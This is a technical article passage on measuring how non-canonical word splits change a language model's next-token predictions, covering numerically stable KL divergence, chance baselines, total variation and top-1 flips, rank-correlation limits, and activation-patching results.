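An FP32 output layer can't correct rounding errors from earlier layers. Du and colleagues recalculated only the output layer in FP32, at steps where the margin was small. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of prompts with identical BF16 and FP16 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of 8 or more, where error from the rest of the model dominated. For a study of isolated words, running the whole model in FP32 is simpler. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model then take up about 28 gigabytes.

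Any remaining ties need the same fixed rule for both prompts, such as choosing the token with the lower vocabulary index. Choosing at random for each prompt would be worse, because two identical distributions with two tokens tied for first would disagree half the time. The fixed rule can also create agreement, so the experimenter should report how many ties occurred and whether the result changes when they are excluded.

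### Errors in very small KL values

Even when the logits are accurate, the usual formula can give a wrong KL for two nearly equal distributions. For two tokens with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.5001, 0.4999), the terms p log(p/q) are about −0.0001 and +0.0001. They almost cancel, leaving a KL of 0.00000002 nats, about 5,000 times smaller than either term. Rounding 0.5001 to FP32 can alone change a term by up to 0.00000003, which is more than the KL itself. In FP16, both values of q round to 0.5 and the KL comes out as exactly 0.

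In this effect, called cancellation, the subtraction removes the leading digits that the terms share and leaves mostly rounding error. Yang and colleagues tested the KL functions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and found that results become unreliable when the true KL is near the format's rounding error, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32 and 0.0005 in FP16.

In a test of quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, one 8-bit version had a true average KL of 0.00045 nats. PyTorch's standard KL function, running in FP16, underestimated this average by 19 per cent and returned negative values for 30.2 per cent of tokens, although KL can't be negative. For another 8-bit version, with a true average KL of 0.0018 nats, it underestimated the average by 4.4 per cent and returned negative values for 12.3 per cent of tokens. A second PyTorch function returned infinity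 for about 98 per cent of tokens because many small probabilities had become zero in FP16.

PyTorch users have reported negative KL divergences since 2019, and the usual advice is to clamp them, or replace them with zero. This removes the visible errors but leaves the other wrong values unchanged. For the first 8-bit model, 99.0 per cent of the token values were wrong by at least 1 per cent, so most of the wrong values were positive and looked plausible. Clamping also raises the average, because it changes only the negative values.

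The corrected PyTorch function overestimated the first model's average KL by 16.5 per cent when given the same rounded probabilities. Its calculation was exact for those inputs, but the software had already lost information by rounding them. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate KL from the logits.

As before, let Dᵢ be the change in token i's logit from the canonical input to the split one. Let r be the most likely token after the split, and let δᵢ = D_r − Dᵢ. Then

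wᵢ = δᵢ − log(1 + Σⱼ qⱼ(exp(δⱼ) − 1)),

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ qᵢ (wᵢ exp(wᵢ) − exp(wᵢ) + 1).

Here wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ), so qᵢ exp(wᵢ) = pᵢ. Each term is therefore pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − pᵢ + qᵢ, the breakdown used earlier to find which tokens contribute most to KL. None of the terms is negative, so they can't cancel. For small wᵢ, the bracket is wᵢ²/2 + wᵢ³/3 + …, and the program adds up this series instead of subtracting nearly equal numbers. Mathematical libraries also have expm1 and log1p, which calculate exp(x) − 1 and log(1 + x) accurately when x is small. In the example with two tokens, each term is 0.5 × 0.0002²/2, and the sum is the correct 0.00000002.

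Converting the logits to FP32 before the softmax is enough for most split-word studies. In FP32, the standard function gave the right average for both 8-bit models, to the nearest tenth of a per cent. For the 4-bit and 3-bit models, with a KL of 0.1 to 1 nat, every method that returned a finite number was within 0.1 per cent of the true average. Cancellation matters even less for a failed split with a KL of 1 nat or more.

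The exception is the noise floor. For the FP16 cached run in the table above, whose true KL is 0.000018, the standard function in FP16 was off by 684 per cent and gave a negative average. For the FP32 runs, it was off by more than 2,000 per cent. The floor of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in Chodavarapu and Xu's paper is also too small for ordinary FP32 formulas to resolve, so part of it may be error in the KL calculation. Measuring a floor this low requires the formula above or 64-bit arithmetic.

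PyTorch's "mean" setting makes KL values of any size too small, because it divides by the number of positions multiplied by the size of the vocabulary. With Llama-2-7B's 32,000-token vocabulary, the 4.51 nats for show + n would appear as 0.00014. The "batchmean" setting divides by the number of rows, which gives the average KL per prediction when each row holds one next-token distribution.

### The shuffled-pair baseline

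Comparing each split input with the canonical input of an unrelated word shows what values the three measures take when the words have nothing in common. For example, c + ried can be compared with "gender", and g + ender with "shown". The experimenter can shuffle the word list so that no split is paired with its own word or a related one, such as "show" with "shown", then recalculate all three measures and average over several shuffles. The model doesn't have to run again, because the distributions already exist.

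The resulting agreement is above zero because some tokens are likely after many different words. For example, a comma is among the three most likely tokens after "gender", "cried" and c + ried. Because they share the comma, c + ried and "gender" have a top-5 overlap of at least 0.20, which is no lower than the overlap between ge + nder and "gender".

For top-1 agreement, the expected baseline is

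Σₜ sₜ uₜ,

where sₜ is the share of canonical inputs after which token t is the most likely, and uₜ is the same share for split inputs. If a comma came first after 20 per cent of the canonical inputs and 15 per cent of the split ones, it would add 3 percentage points. For top-5 overlap, sₜ and uₜ are the shares of top-five lists that contain the token, and the sum is divided by five. If the comma, the full stop, "and", "the" and "in" each appeared in 40 per cent of the lists on both sides, they would produce an overlap of 0.16 between unrelated words.

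KL divergence needs a separate baseline for each word, because it depends heavily on how concentrated the canonical distribution p is. After "corpor", the model gives "ate" a probability of 82.9 per cent. If it gave "ate" only 0.01 per cent after an unrelated input, the KL would be at least 7.2 nats, whatever the other tokens' probabilities. For a word with a flatter distribution, an unrelated input might give only 3 or 4 nats. The experimenter should therefore keep p fixed, compute its KL against the predictions for many other words' split inputs, and take the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme values.

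Busigin and Pinter do not report a shuffled-pair baseline, but one of their activation-patching experiments includes something similar. They paired a successful split, such as po + or, with a failed one that shares a piece, such as err + or, and tested whether copying values from the first run into the second moved it towards "poor". If they scored the predictions for err + or against "poor" before copying anything, as the design implies, they were comparing mismatched words. On average, top-1 agreement was 3.5 per cent, top-5 overlap was 0.13 and KL divergence was 3.75 nats. For pairs with the same first piece, the averages were 1.9 per cent, 0.11 and 4.14 nats. A true shuffled baseline could differ somewhat, since the words in these pairs share a piece and the splits being scored had all failed.

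When the word being tested is in a sentence, a stricter baseline keeps the sentence and changes only the word. For example, it compares "The results are shown", with "shown" split into several tokens, against "The results are gender". Two words in unrelated sentences are a weaker baseline because their predictions will have little in common, partly because the sentences differ. If agreement is already high when only the word changes, the sentence accounts for most of the agreement.

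### Placing a score between the two ends

For top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap, the position of a score between the two ends is

(score − shuffled baseline) / (score for repeated runs − shuffled baseline).

The score is 0 when the splits do no better than unrelated words and 1 when they do as well as a second run of the canonical input. Busigin and Pinter use a similar scale for their patching results, with failed splits at one end and successful splits at the other. If the repeated runs agreed perfectly, the formula for top-1 agreement would be Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for agreement by chance.

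If the shuffled baseline for top-5 overlap is 0.13 and repeated runs score 0.98, an average overlap of 0.30 is (0.30 − 0.13)/(0.98 − 0.13) = 0.20 of the way from the baseline to the repeated-run score. The correction matters less for top-1 agreement, where the baseline is lower. With a baseline of 3.5 per cent and a repeated-run score of 98 per cent, an agreement rate of 60 per cent is still about 0.60 of the way. These rescaled scores are meant for averages over many words, because the top-5 overlap for one word can take only six values.

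Unlike top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap, KL falls as predictions become more similar, and it is less well suited to being reported as a single position between the two baselines. On a linear scale from the shuffled baseline (3.75 nats) to the noise floor (0.0011 nats), sh + own (0.06) is 98 per cent of the way to the floor and med + ian (0.31) is 92 per cent of the way, although the KL for med + ian is five times as large. A logarithmic scale would put sh + own at 51 per cent, but switching from BF16 to FP32 would lower the floor to 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and move the same split to 17 per cent. Reporting the KL value itself beside the two baselines is clearer.

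A score's position between the shuffled and repeated-run baselines also becomes unreliable when the baselines are close together. If top-1 agreement on a predictable sentence is 90 per cent for the shuffled baseline and 98 per cent for repeated runs, a change of 2 percentage points in the measured score moves its position by a quarter of the distance between them.

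## When the three measures disagree

KL divergence, top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap can give conflicting results for the same pair of prompts, even after accounting for noise and chance, because each depends on a different part of the distribution. This table gives constructed examples.

| Change from p to q | KL (nats) | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 overlap | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling leader: the top token goes from 0.95 to 0.40 and all others grow in proportion | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | Same ranking, much less confidence |
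| Near-tie: two leaders at 0.30 and 0.29 swap | 0.0003 | 0 | 1 | A flip with almost no change behind it |
| Reshuffled tail: the top token stays at 0.99, while four tokens at 0.002 and four at 0.0002 trade places | 0.017 | 1 | 0.2 | Changes among tokens the model will hardly ever produce |

If only the top token's logit changes, a drop of 3.35 can lower that token's probability from 95 to 40 per cent and make every other token twelve times as likely. Top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap both remain 1, provided the second most likely token started below 3.3 per cent and so stays second. Greedy decoding would choose the same token after both prompts, but sampling would choose it 40 per cent of the time instead of 95.

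The near-tie shows the opposite pattern. The top token changes, but the KL is only 0.01 × log(0.30/0.29), about four times the minimum for such a change. Rounding in a 16-bit format can cause a swap this small, so the change isn't evidence that the model processed the word incorrectly.

The distribution with the reshuffled tail is one of the peaked distributions discussed under top-5 overlap. The four tokens that drop out of the list together had 0.8 per cent of the probability.

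KL divergence is about fifty times as large for the reshuffled tail as for the near-tie, although fewer than one sampled token in a hundred would come from the tail. This is because KL depends on the ratios between probabilities, and the probability of each of the eight tail tokens changed by a factor of ten. A measure based on differences in probability ranks the cases differently.

### Total variation

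In symbols, total variation is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The sum counts every shift twice, once where probability leaves and once where it arrives, and the factor of one half corrects for this. *Accuracy is Not Enough* describes the result as the smallest share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Case | KL (nats) | Total variation | √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
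| Falling leader | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Near-tie | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Reshuffled tail | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

By this measure, the reshuffled tail is the smallest change of the three.

Total variation has a concrete meaning in speculative sampling, the form of speculative decoding that preserves the large target model's output distribution. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) describes a draft model generating several tokens, after which the target model computes its own distributions at all those positions in parallel. Let q be the draft distribution at one position and p the target's. In the rule given by *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the target accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(p − q, 0).

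The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the chance that it proposes x and the target accepts is

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate, which equals 1 − TV(p, q).

Suppose that, in the falling-leader case, the model drafts tokens from the split input's distribution, q, and checks them against the canonical input's distribution, p. The leader makes up 40 per cent of the drafted tokens and is always accepted. Other tokens make up the remaining 60 per cent, and one in twelve of these is accepted, or 5 per cent of all drafted tokens. The acceptance rate is therefore 45 per cent, which is 1 − 0.55. Every rejected token is replaced by the leader, because no other token has a higher probability under p than under q. The leader therefore makes up 40 + 55 = 95 per cent of the output, the same as after the canonical input.

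Total variation measures the difference between two distributions without counting the randomness they share. Drawing one token independently from each distribution and counting matches would be a poor substitute, because two identical distributions that give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each would match only half the time. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out that this method can reject tokens even when the same model drafts and checks them. Speculative sampling accepts every token in that situation, and its acceptance rate is the best possible for single-step drafts.

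Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2).

A low KL therefore guarantees a low total variation, but total variation can also be low when KL is high. The last column of the table above gives the maximum total variation possible for each KL. Total variation is close to this limit in the falling leader and near-tie examples, but only about a thirteenth of it in the reshuffled tail example. When KL is above 2 nats, the limit is useless because it exceeds 1, the highest value total variation can take.

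*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses the inequality to bound how well any yes-or-no test can tell a model's text from its training text. The same reasoning applies to a single token. If total variation is 0.007, the probability that the next token has a given property, such as being a noun or beginning a new word, differs by at most 0.7 percentage points between the two prompts.

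Busigin and Pinter don't report total variation, but their published probabilities give a lower bound. The combined probability of the three leading tokens after "shown" is 4.1 percentage points lower after sh + own, so total variation is at least 0.04. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.17. After show + n, the combined probability of the same tokens is at least 30 points lower, so total variation is at least 0.30, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful upper limit.

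### How divergence turns into flips

The top token stays the same in the falling-leader example, where total variation is 0.55, but changes in the near-tie example, where total variation is 0.01. Averaged over many predictions, however, total variation can be closely related to how often the top token changes.

Felicio measured this relation in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several ways of storing weights in fewer bits, setting weights to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. The five corpora were maths problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of the two with the MMLU part in Portuguese, and two sets based on Wikipedia. For most corpora, the original model first continued each prompt. The original and the altered copy then predicted every token of that text, a procedure called teacher forcing, so their predictions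 lined up position by position.

Felicio divided each copy's flip rate by its mean total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So a mean total variation of 0.10 usually meant that 9 to 13 per cent of the most likely tokens had changed.

The flip rate also grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, but the factor depended on the model and the corpus. Across 54 combinations, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. At a mean KL of 0.04 nats, whose square root is 0.2, these factors give flip rates from 2.6 to 11 per cent.

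### Why flips follow the square root of KL

Suppose a disturbance changes the logits by small random amounts, and then doubles in size.

1. The gap between the two leading logits now moves twice as far.
2. A flip needs a gap narrower than the movement. If narrow gaps of different widths are about equally common, twice as many positions are within reach, so the flip rate doubles.
3. KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, so it quadruples.

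The flip rate therefore grows in proportion to √KL. In symbols, with ρ the share of positions per nat of log-probability margin, measured close to zero, and Δg the change in the margin,

flip rate ≈ ½ ρ E|Δg|.

The factor of one half is there because only a shift of the margin towards zero can change the top token. Felicio found that a median of 50.4 per cent of shifts went in that direction. If ρ is 0.2 per nat and the margin moves by 0.1 nats on average, about 1 per cent of the top tokens change.

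Total variation also grows in proportion to the disturbance, so its ratio to flips stays steady. To see why the ratio is close to one, suppose that only two tokens compete, with probabilities a and 1 − a. A small change in the margin then moves a(1 − a)|Δg| of probability from one to the other. This is largest at a tie, where it is a quarter of |Δg|, and shrinks as the margin widens. If margins are evenly spread, the average over all positions is again ½ ρ E|Δg|, the same as the flip rate, although only a few positions flip while many others shift slightly.

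Real text departs from this picture in two ways. Narrow margins are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. These effects nearly cancelled in Felicio's data, so the ratio near one is an empirical regularity. Felicio proved an upper limit on flips in terms of total variation, but the altered copies reached a median of only 16 per cent of it.

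### What averaging does to KL

The KL factor varies fourfold mostly because reports average KL over positions before the reader takes the square root.

Two texts of 100 positions can have the same mean KL, 0.01 nats, but different expected numbers of top-1 flips. In the first text, every position has a KL of 0.01. In the second, 16 positions have a KL of 0.0625 and the other 84 have a KL of zero. If the chance of a flip at each position is proportional to the square root of the KL there, the expected number of flips is proportional to 100 × 0.1 = 10 for the first text and 16 × 0.25 = 4 for the second, so the second should have only 40 per cent as many.

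Felicio measures this effect by dividing the mean of the square roots by the square root of the mean. This ratio is 1 for the first text and 0.4 for the second. In the experiments, its median was 0.38 on maths problems, where the models were nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence was concentrated in a few positions. The median was 0.75 on natural Wikipedia text, where uncertainty was more widespread. The ratio accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the KL factor.

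Averaging doesn't cause this problem for total variation, because total variation needs no square root afterwards. The difference matters most when comparing published figures. Felicio took all pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent and counted how often each measure was lower for the copy with more flips.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
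|---|---|---|
| Same model and corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Jensen-Shannon divergence has almost the same weakness as KL, because it also grows with the square of a small disturbance. The ratio between its square root and the flip rate varied 3.6-fold, compared with 1.33-fold for total variation. Taking the square root at each position before averaging would avoid most of the problem, but published reports rarely include the figures needed to do this.

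Felicio tested total variation and KL in speculative decoding, using each to predict how often a target model would accept draft tokens. The tests used greedy decoding in the serving software vLLM. Predictions from total variation had mean errors of 1.1 to 2.4 per cent. Predictions from KL, with a factor taken from earlier texts, were off by 2.5 to 5.1 per cent on maths problems and 18 to 22 per cent on code.

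### Where the relation breaks down

The square-root relation holds up to about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, Felicio found about 21 per cent more flips than the relation predicts. With weights stored in 2 bits, almost every top token had already changed, so a rise in KL could add hardly any flips. Even there, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within 25 per cent of its usual value.

Felicio also recorded predictions for new data before generating the data. On Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, but the predicted KL factor was off by more than the 15 per cent tolerance for five of them. A second test used three new models and included compressed versions in the form people run them. Of 38 such versions, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. For one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, the median ratio on code was only 0.91.

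*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) found larger departures in a different kind of model, Laya, which has 421 million parameters, reads a question and gives a probability for each of several named options. On 1,221 items similar to Laya's training data, rounding the weights gave a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, similar to Felicio's result, while deleting layers gave 0.07. The deletions changed the scale of the probabilities but mostly left the leading option in place, as in the falling-leader case. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9 per cent of the decisions on these items.

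The ratio can also be too high. On 800 public benchmark questions unlike anything in Laya's training, rounding gave a median ratio of 1.83. Laya's predictions on these questions were uncertain, with a median log-probability margin of 0.7 nats, compared with 5.7 on the familiar items. Khan and Tiwari suggest that the many near-ties explain the extra flips, though they did not test this separately.

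*Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a 4-bit model with a total variation of 0.56 but only 4.84 per cent flips. The ratio of these figures doesn't test Felicio's relation, though the result looks like another exception to it. The flips were changes between correct and incorrect answers on multiple-choice questions, while the total variation covered the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt.

### Whether the relation carries over to altered prompts

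Felicio changed the model and kept the prompt fixed, whereas splitting a word changes only the prompt. The derivation doesn't depend on what caused the logits to change, so the relation could also hold when the prompt changes. It also held in some comparisons of separate models. In 20 pairs of a large model and a smaller related one, total variation predicted the flip rate with a mean error of 3.6 per cent, but both models in each pair received the same text.

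The size of the change is one reason for doubt. In Busigin and Pinter's table of examples, the five failed splits have KL values from 3.85 to 9.54 nats, with corpo + r the highest. These are extreme cases, but even the 20% of splits with the lowest canonicity have a KL of 1.86. Felicio's main results cover values up to about 2 nats. Beyond that, a ratio near one could mean very little, because the ratio has to be close to one if nearly every top token flips and total variation is close to its maximum of 1.

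The direction of the change may matter more. The explanation for the ratio assumes that logits move roughly as they would under random noise, and Felicio warns that other kinds of change need checking. In Felicio's data, at KL values below 0.25 nats, a median of 87 per cent of flips were swaps between the two leading tokens. Busigin and Pinter's table contains six flips, and the canonical runner-up didn't take first place in any of them. After show + n, for example, the new leader is "ights", apparently because the model is reading another word. Six selected examples are weak evidence, and five of them are failed splits with a very high KL, but the pattern doesn't look like random noise.

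Published averages allow a rough check. In the pairs that Busigin and Pinter built for activation patching, one group of successful splits had a KL of 0.43 nats and a flip rate of 39.6 per cent, and the other had 0.30 nats and 36.0 per cent. Dividing the flip rate by the square root of KL gives 0.60 and 0.66, slightly above the highest factor Felicio found. By Pinsker's inequality, mean total variation was at most 0.46 and 0.39, so the ratio of flip rate to total variation was at least 0.85 and 0.93. If total variation was as small relative to √KL as in Felicio's models, these ratios would be at least 1.2 and 1.3. Isolated words leave many continuations open, so narrow margins may raise the ratio, as they perhaps did for Laya.

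A direct test would use many split words in ordinary sentences. It would compute KL, total variation and flips at the end of each word and at several later positions, where the effect should be weaker. It would then group the predictions by total variation and divide each group's flip rate by its mean total variation. The middle groups matter most, because the ratio can't be far from one when nearly every prediction has flipped.

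The test also needs a control for the margins in the chosen text. Felicio's method is to add random noise to the canonical logits until the KL matches that of the splits, then compute the same ratio. If splits and noise give similar ratios, the relation carries over for that text. If they differ, the direction of the change matters and the margins alone can't explain the result. The experimenter should set the acceptable range beforehand, for instance Felicio's 0.89 to 1.29, and repeat the test on several models. Busigin and Pinter's released code and data would be a good starting point.

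Paraphrases need a different control because they change the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares each edit of interest with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. Swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed the model's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases, while paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1 per cent. Measuring total variation for both kinds of edit would show whether they produce the same number of flips per unit of total variation.

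### When to report total variation as well

Total variation is worth adding when software will sample from the model, and the experimenter should compute it at the temperature the software will use. It is also useful when KL and the rank measures disagree, since it distinguishes a large loss of confidence from a reshuffling of unlikely tokens. It also helps in comparisons across word lists or models, because mean KL depends on how unevenly the divergence is spread.

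KL is usually enough to rank splits of the same words in the same model. If only greedy output matters, counting how often the top-1 token changes is more direct and requires no assumption about how these changes relate to total variation.

Total variation shouldn't replace KL, because it hardly distinguishes between severe failures. If a token's probability falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it loses 4.9 percentage points, and a further fall to 0.001 per cent adds only about a tenth of a point. KL keeps rising as the probability of a plausible continuation approaches zero.

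A program that already has both full distributions can calculate total variation in one more line of code. Truncating them to 64 tokens and a merged tail, as for KL, usually changes the result only slightly. In Felicio's check on compressed models, the full value was higher than the truncated one by 0.1 per cent at the median and 7 per cent at the 95th percentile.

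## Summarising many pairs: the results for split English words

One split of "shown" leaves a model's predictions almost unchanged, while another badly disrupts them. To find out how often each happens, an experimenter has to score thousands of splits and summarise the results. Busigin and Pinter did this for English words and also tested whether the model's internal vectors explain which splits disrupt its predictions.

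### Twelve models and their splits

The twelve open models come from eight families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia, BLOOM, Llama 2 and Gemma 2) and have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The newest family, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for the far larger models of 2026.

Busigin and Pinter scored every two-piece split of each model's single-token words on all three measures, and compared the internal vectors after every layer. Most of their published figures are for Llama-2-7B, with 8,933 words. They list the same number of words for BLOOM-7B1, which has a different tokenizer, so one of the two counts may be a mistake. They don't report how many splits the words produced.

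### Canonicity and the predictions

Busigin and Pinter calculate canonicity after the second-to-last layer, as the cosine similarity between the vector for a split word and the vector for the same word as a single token. By then the model has done most of its computation, but the final layer hasn't yet reshaped the vector to predict the next token.

To check this choice, Busigin and Pinter ranked all the splits by cosine similarity at each layer and by each of the three measures, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. In all twelve models, the correlation rose with depth, peaked near the second-to-last layer, and dropped sharply at the final layer. Choosing the layer with the highest correlation usually exaggerates that correlation, but the risk is small here because the correlations level off over the late layers and a neighbouring layer would have given a similar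 result.

They then sorted the splits by canonicity and compared the top and bottom fifths.

| Splits | Mean canonicity | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.97 | 78% | 0.09 |
| Bottom fifth | 0.65 | 24% | 1.86 |

Even in the top fifth, the most likely token changes for more than one split in five. Rounding can explain only a small part of this, since it changed about 2 per cent of top tokens in the BF16 test described earlier. Narrow margins probably explain more, because many continuations are about equally likely after an isolated word. For a word like "median", a KL many times smaller than 0.09 is enough to change the top token.

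Even in the bottom fifth, many splits have probably kept part of the word's meaning. When Busigin and Pinter compared splits with the wrong word in their later experiment, top-1 agreement was about 3 per cent and KL about 4 nats, and the bottom fifth is clearly better on both measures. Its mean canonicity of 0.65 is also well above the 0.26 to 0.36 of the five failed splits in their table of examples.

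Busigin and Pinter don't give figures for the middle three fifths. If agreement there is between 24 and 78 per cent, overall agreement is between 35 and 67 per cent. Their results show that low canonicity goes with changed predictions, but not how often an average split changes the top token.

### The last piece as the start of a new word

Of the two splits of "advanced" mentioned at the start, ad + vanced gives a KL of only 0.05. After advance + d, the model fails by continuing as if the "d" began a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

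The way the model joins two pieces may explain why. The vector at the last position starts as the model's stored vector for "d" alone. In layer 1 (the second layer), attention adds information about the first piece. A feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then combines this information with the "d". If that step fails, the vector may still mostly represent a "d", and the model would continue it like any other "d".

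Busigin and Pinter conclude that low canonicity means the model treats the last piece as the start of a new word. Their examples support this only in part. The explanation clearly fits advance + d, show + n and media + n, but is harder to see after ge + nder, where the leading predictions are "8", "k" and a hyphen, or after corpo + r, where they are "ison", "lub" and "re". These examples all come from a handful of extreme cases.

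An experimenter could test the explanation on every failed split by running the model on the last piece alone. If "show" has little or no effect on the model's predictions after show + n, they should be much closer to those after a lone "n" than to those after "shown". The share of failed splits that pass this test would measure how common the pattern is.

### Why the three correlations aren't comparable

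At layer 30 of Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation with cosine similarity is −0.86 for KL, +0.71 for top-5 overlap and +0.45 for top-1 agreement. The KL correlation is negative because KL falls as the vectors become more alike. The correlation for top-1 agreement is weaker than for KL partly because top-1 agreement has only two values, so most splits tie with each other, and ties keep a rank correlation below 1.

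Busigin and Pinter don't discuss this limit, but it is easy to derive. Suppose that the top token stays the same in a share r of the splits, and that canonicity separates the two groups perfectly. Put the canonicity ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreeing splits fill the top part of the scale, with an average rank of 1 − r/2, and the others have an average rank of (1 − r)/2. The difference between these averages is always ½, so the covariance between agreement and rank is r(1 − r)/2. The standard deviations are √(r(1 − r)) for agreement and 1/√12 for the ranks. Dividing the covariance by both gives the highest possible correlation:

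√(3r(1 − r)).

This is largest when half of the splits agree, where it is √0.75, or 0.87. If only a tenth agree, it is 0.52.

The formulas for tied data in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) lead to the same limit. For a measure with any number of distinct values, the limit is √(1 − Σᵥ sᵥ³), where sᵥ is the share of splits with value v. Top-5 overlap can take six values. The limit would be 0.99 if all six were equally common, and 0.93 if half of the splits had an overlap of 0 and each of the other five values had 10 per cent.

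| Measure | Reported correlation (without sign) | Highest possible | Reported ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.71 | 0.93 to 0.99 (illustrative) | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.45 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The range for top-1 agreement is based on an estimated 35 to 67 per cent of all splits agreeing. Even after the correction, canonicity tracks top-1 agreement less closely than it tracks KL. One likely reason is that a flip depends on both the size of the disturbance and the margin, and canonicity carries no direct information about the margin.

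For a yes-or-no measure, the corrected figure equals Goodman-Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs and can always reach 1. Gamma is also easier to interpret than a correlation of 0.45. A gamma of 0.52 to 0.55 means that when a split that keeps the top token is compared with one that changes it, the split that keeps it has the higher canonicity 76 to 78 per cent of the time.

The problem is worse with Kendall's tau, another common rank correlation. *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) gives its limit for a yes-or-no variable and a continuous one as about 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 0.5. Top-5 overlap may also have many zeros for failed splits, and *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that a correlation in such data can mislead unless readers know its highest and lowest possible values.

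### Replacing one attention output

A correlation across splits doesn't show that the internal state causes the change in predictions. For example, some words might have both unusual vectors and easily disturbed predictions. Busigin and Pinter therefore used activation patching to intervene in the model.

The experiment uses 6,409 pairs of split English words with the same last piece, such as po + or, which succeeds, and err + or, which fails. It has four steps.

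1. Run the model on po + or and save the output of the attention step in layer 1 at the last position.
2. Run it on err + or, but put the saved output in the same place.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue as usual.
4. Compare the next-token distribution with the one after the canonical "poor".

As a control, they repeated the experiment with an attention output from an unrelated word, such as ta + ble.

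| Run | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed split, unaltered | 3.5% | 13.1% | 3.75 |
| Failed split, output from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 13.8% | 3.49 |
| Failed split, output from the successful split | 27.6% | 39.6% | 1.76 |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 70.4% | 0.43 |

The "gap closed" is the distance the replacement moves a score, divided by the full distance from the failed split to the successful one:

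- top-1 agreement: (27.6 − 3.5) / (60.4 − 3.5) = 42%
- top-5 overlap: (39.6 − 13.1) / (70.4 − 13.1) = 46%
- KL divergence: (3.75 − 1.76) / (3.75 − 0.43) = 60%

The unrelated output closes only 1, 1 and 8 per cent of the gaps, so most of the effect depends on which word the output comes from. The gap in canonicity, measured against "poor", closes by 53 per cent. So one attention output in an early layer changes both the internal state near the end of the network and the predictions.

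The replacement makes the model treat err + or more like "poor", rather than helping it recognise the input as "error". This shows that this attention output carries information about the first piece. The effect is largely specific to joining pieces. On a version of the measure that suits both kinds of input, the replacement closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for ordinary two-word inputs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

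A second experiment used pairs with the same first piece, such as fo + lder and fo + od, and replaced the output of layer 1's feed-forward network. The replacement closed 40 per cent of the gap in top-1 agreement, 44 per cent in top-5 overlap and 59 per cent in KL divergence. With the unrelated outputs, the figures were 2, 6 and 12 per cent respectively.

### Why the shares differ

In both experiments, KL has the largest share and top-1 agreement the smallest. This is because KL improves as soon as a likely continuation becomes more probable, while top-1 agreement improves only when the right token becomes the top prediction.

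Suppose the canonical input makes one token practically certain. KL is then minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability after the other input. If this probability is 1 per cent after the failed split, 10 per cent after the replacement and 50 per cent after the successful split, the KL values are 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7 nats. The replacement therefore closes 59 per cent of the gap in KL but only 18 per cent (9/49) of the gap in probability. If another token has a probability of 20 per cent after the replacement, top-1 agreement is still 0, so none of the gap in top-1 agreement has closed. The first token may already be in the top five, though, which helps explain why the share of the gap closed for top-5 overlap lies between the shares for KL and top-1 agreement.

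Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a threshold can make a component with a real effect seem unimportant because it doesn't lift the right answer over the threshold by itself, and can make another seem decisive only because it adds the last increase needed. They recommend computing several measures, at least one of them continuous. Two continuous measures can also disagree. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the last token of the subject's name seemed more important when they measured probability than when they measured the logit difference.

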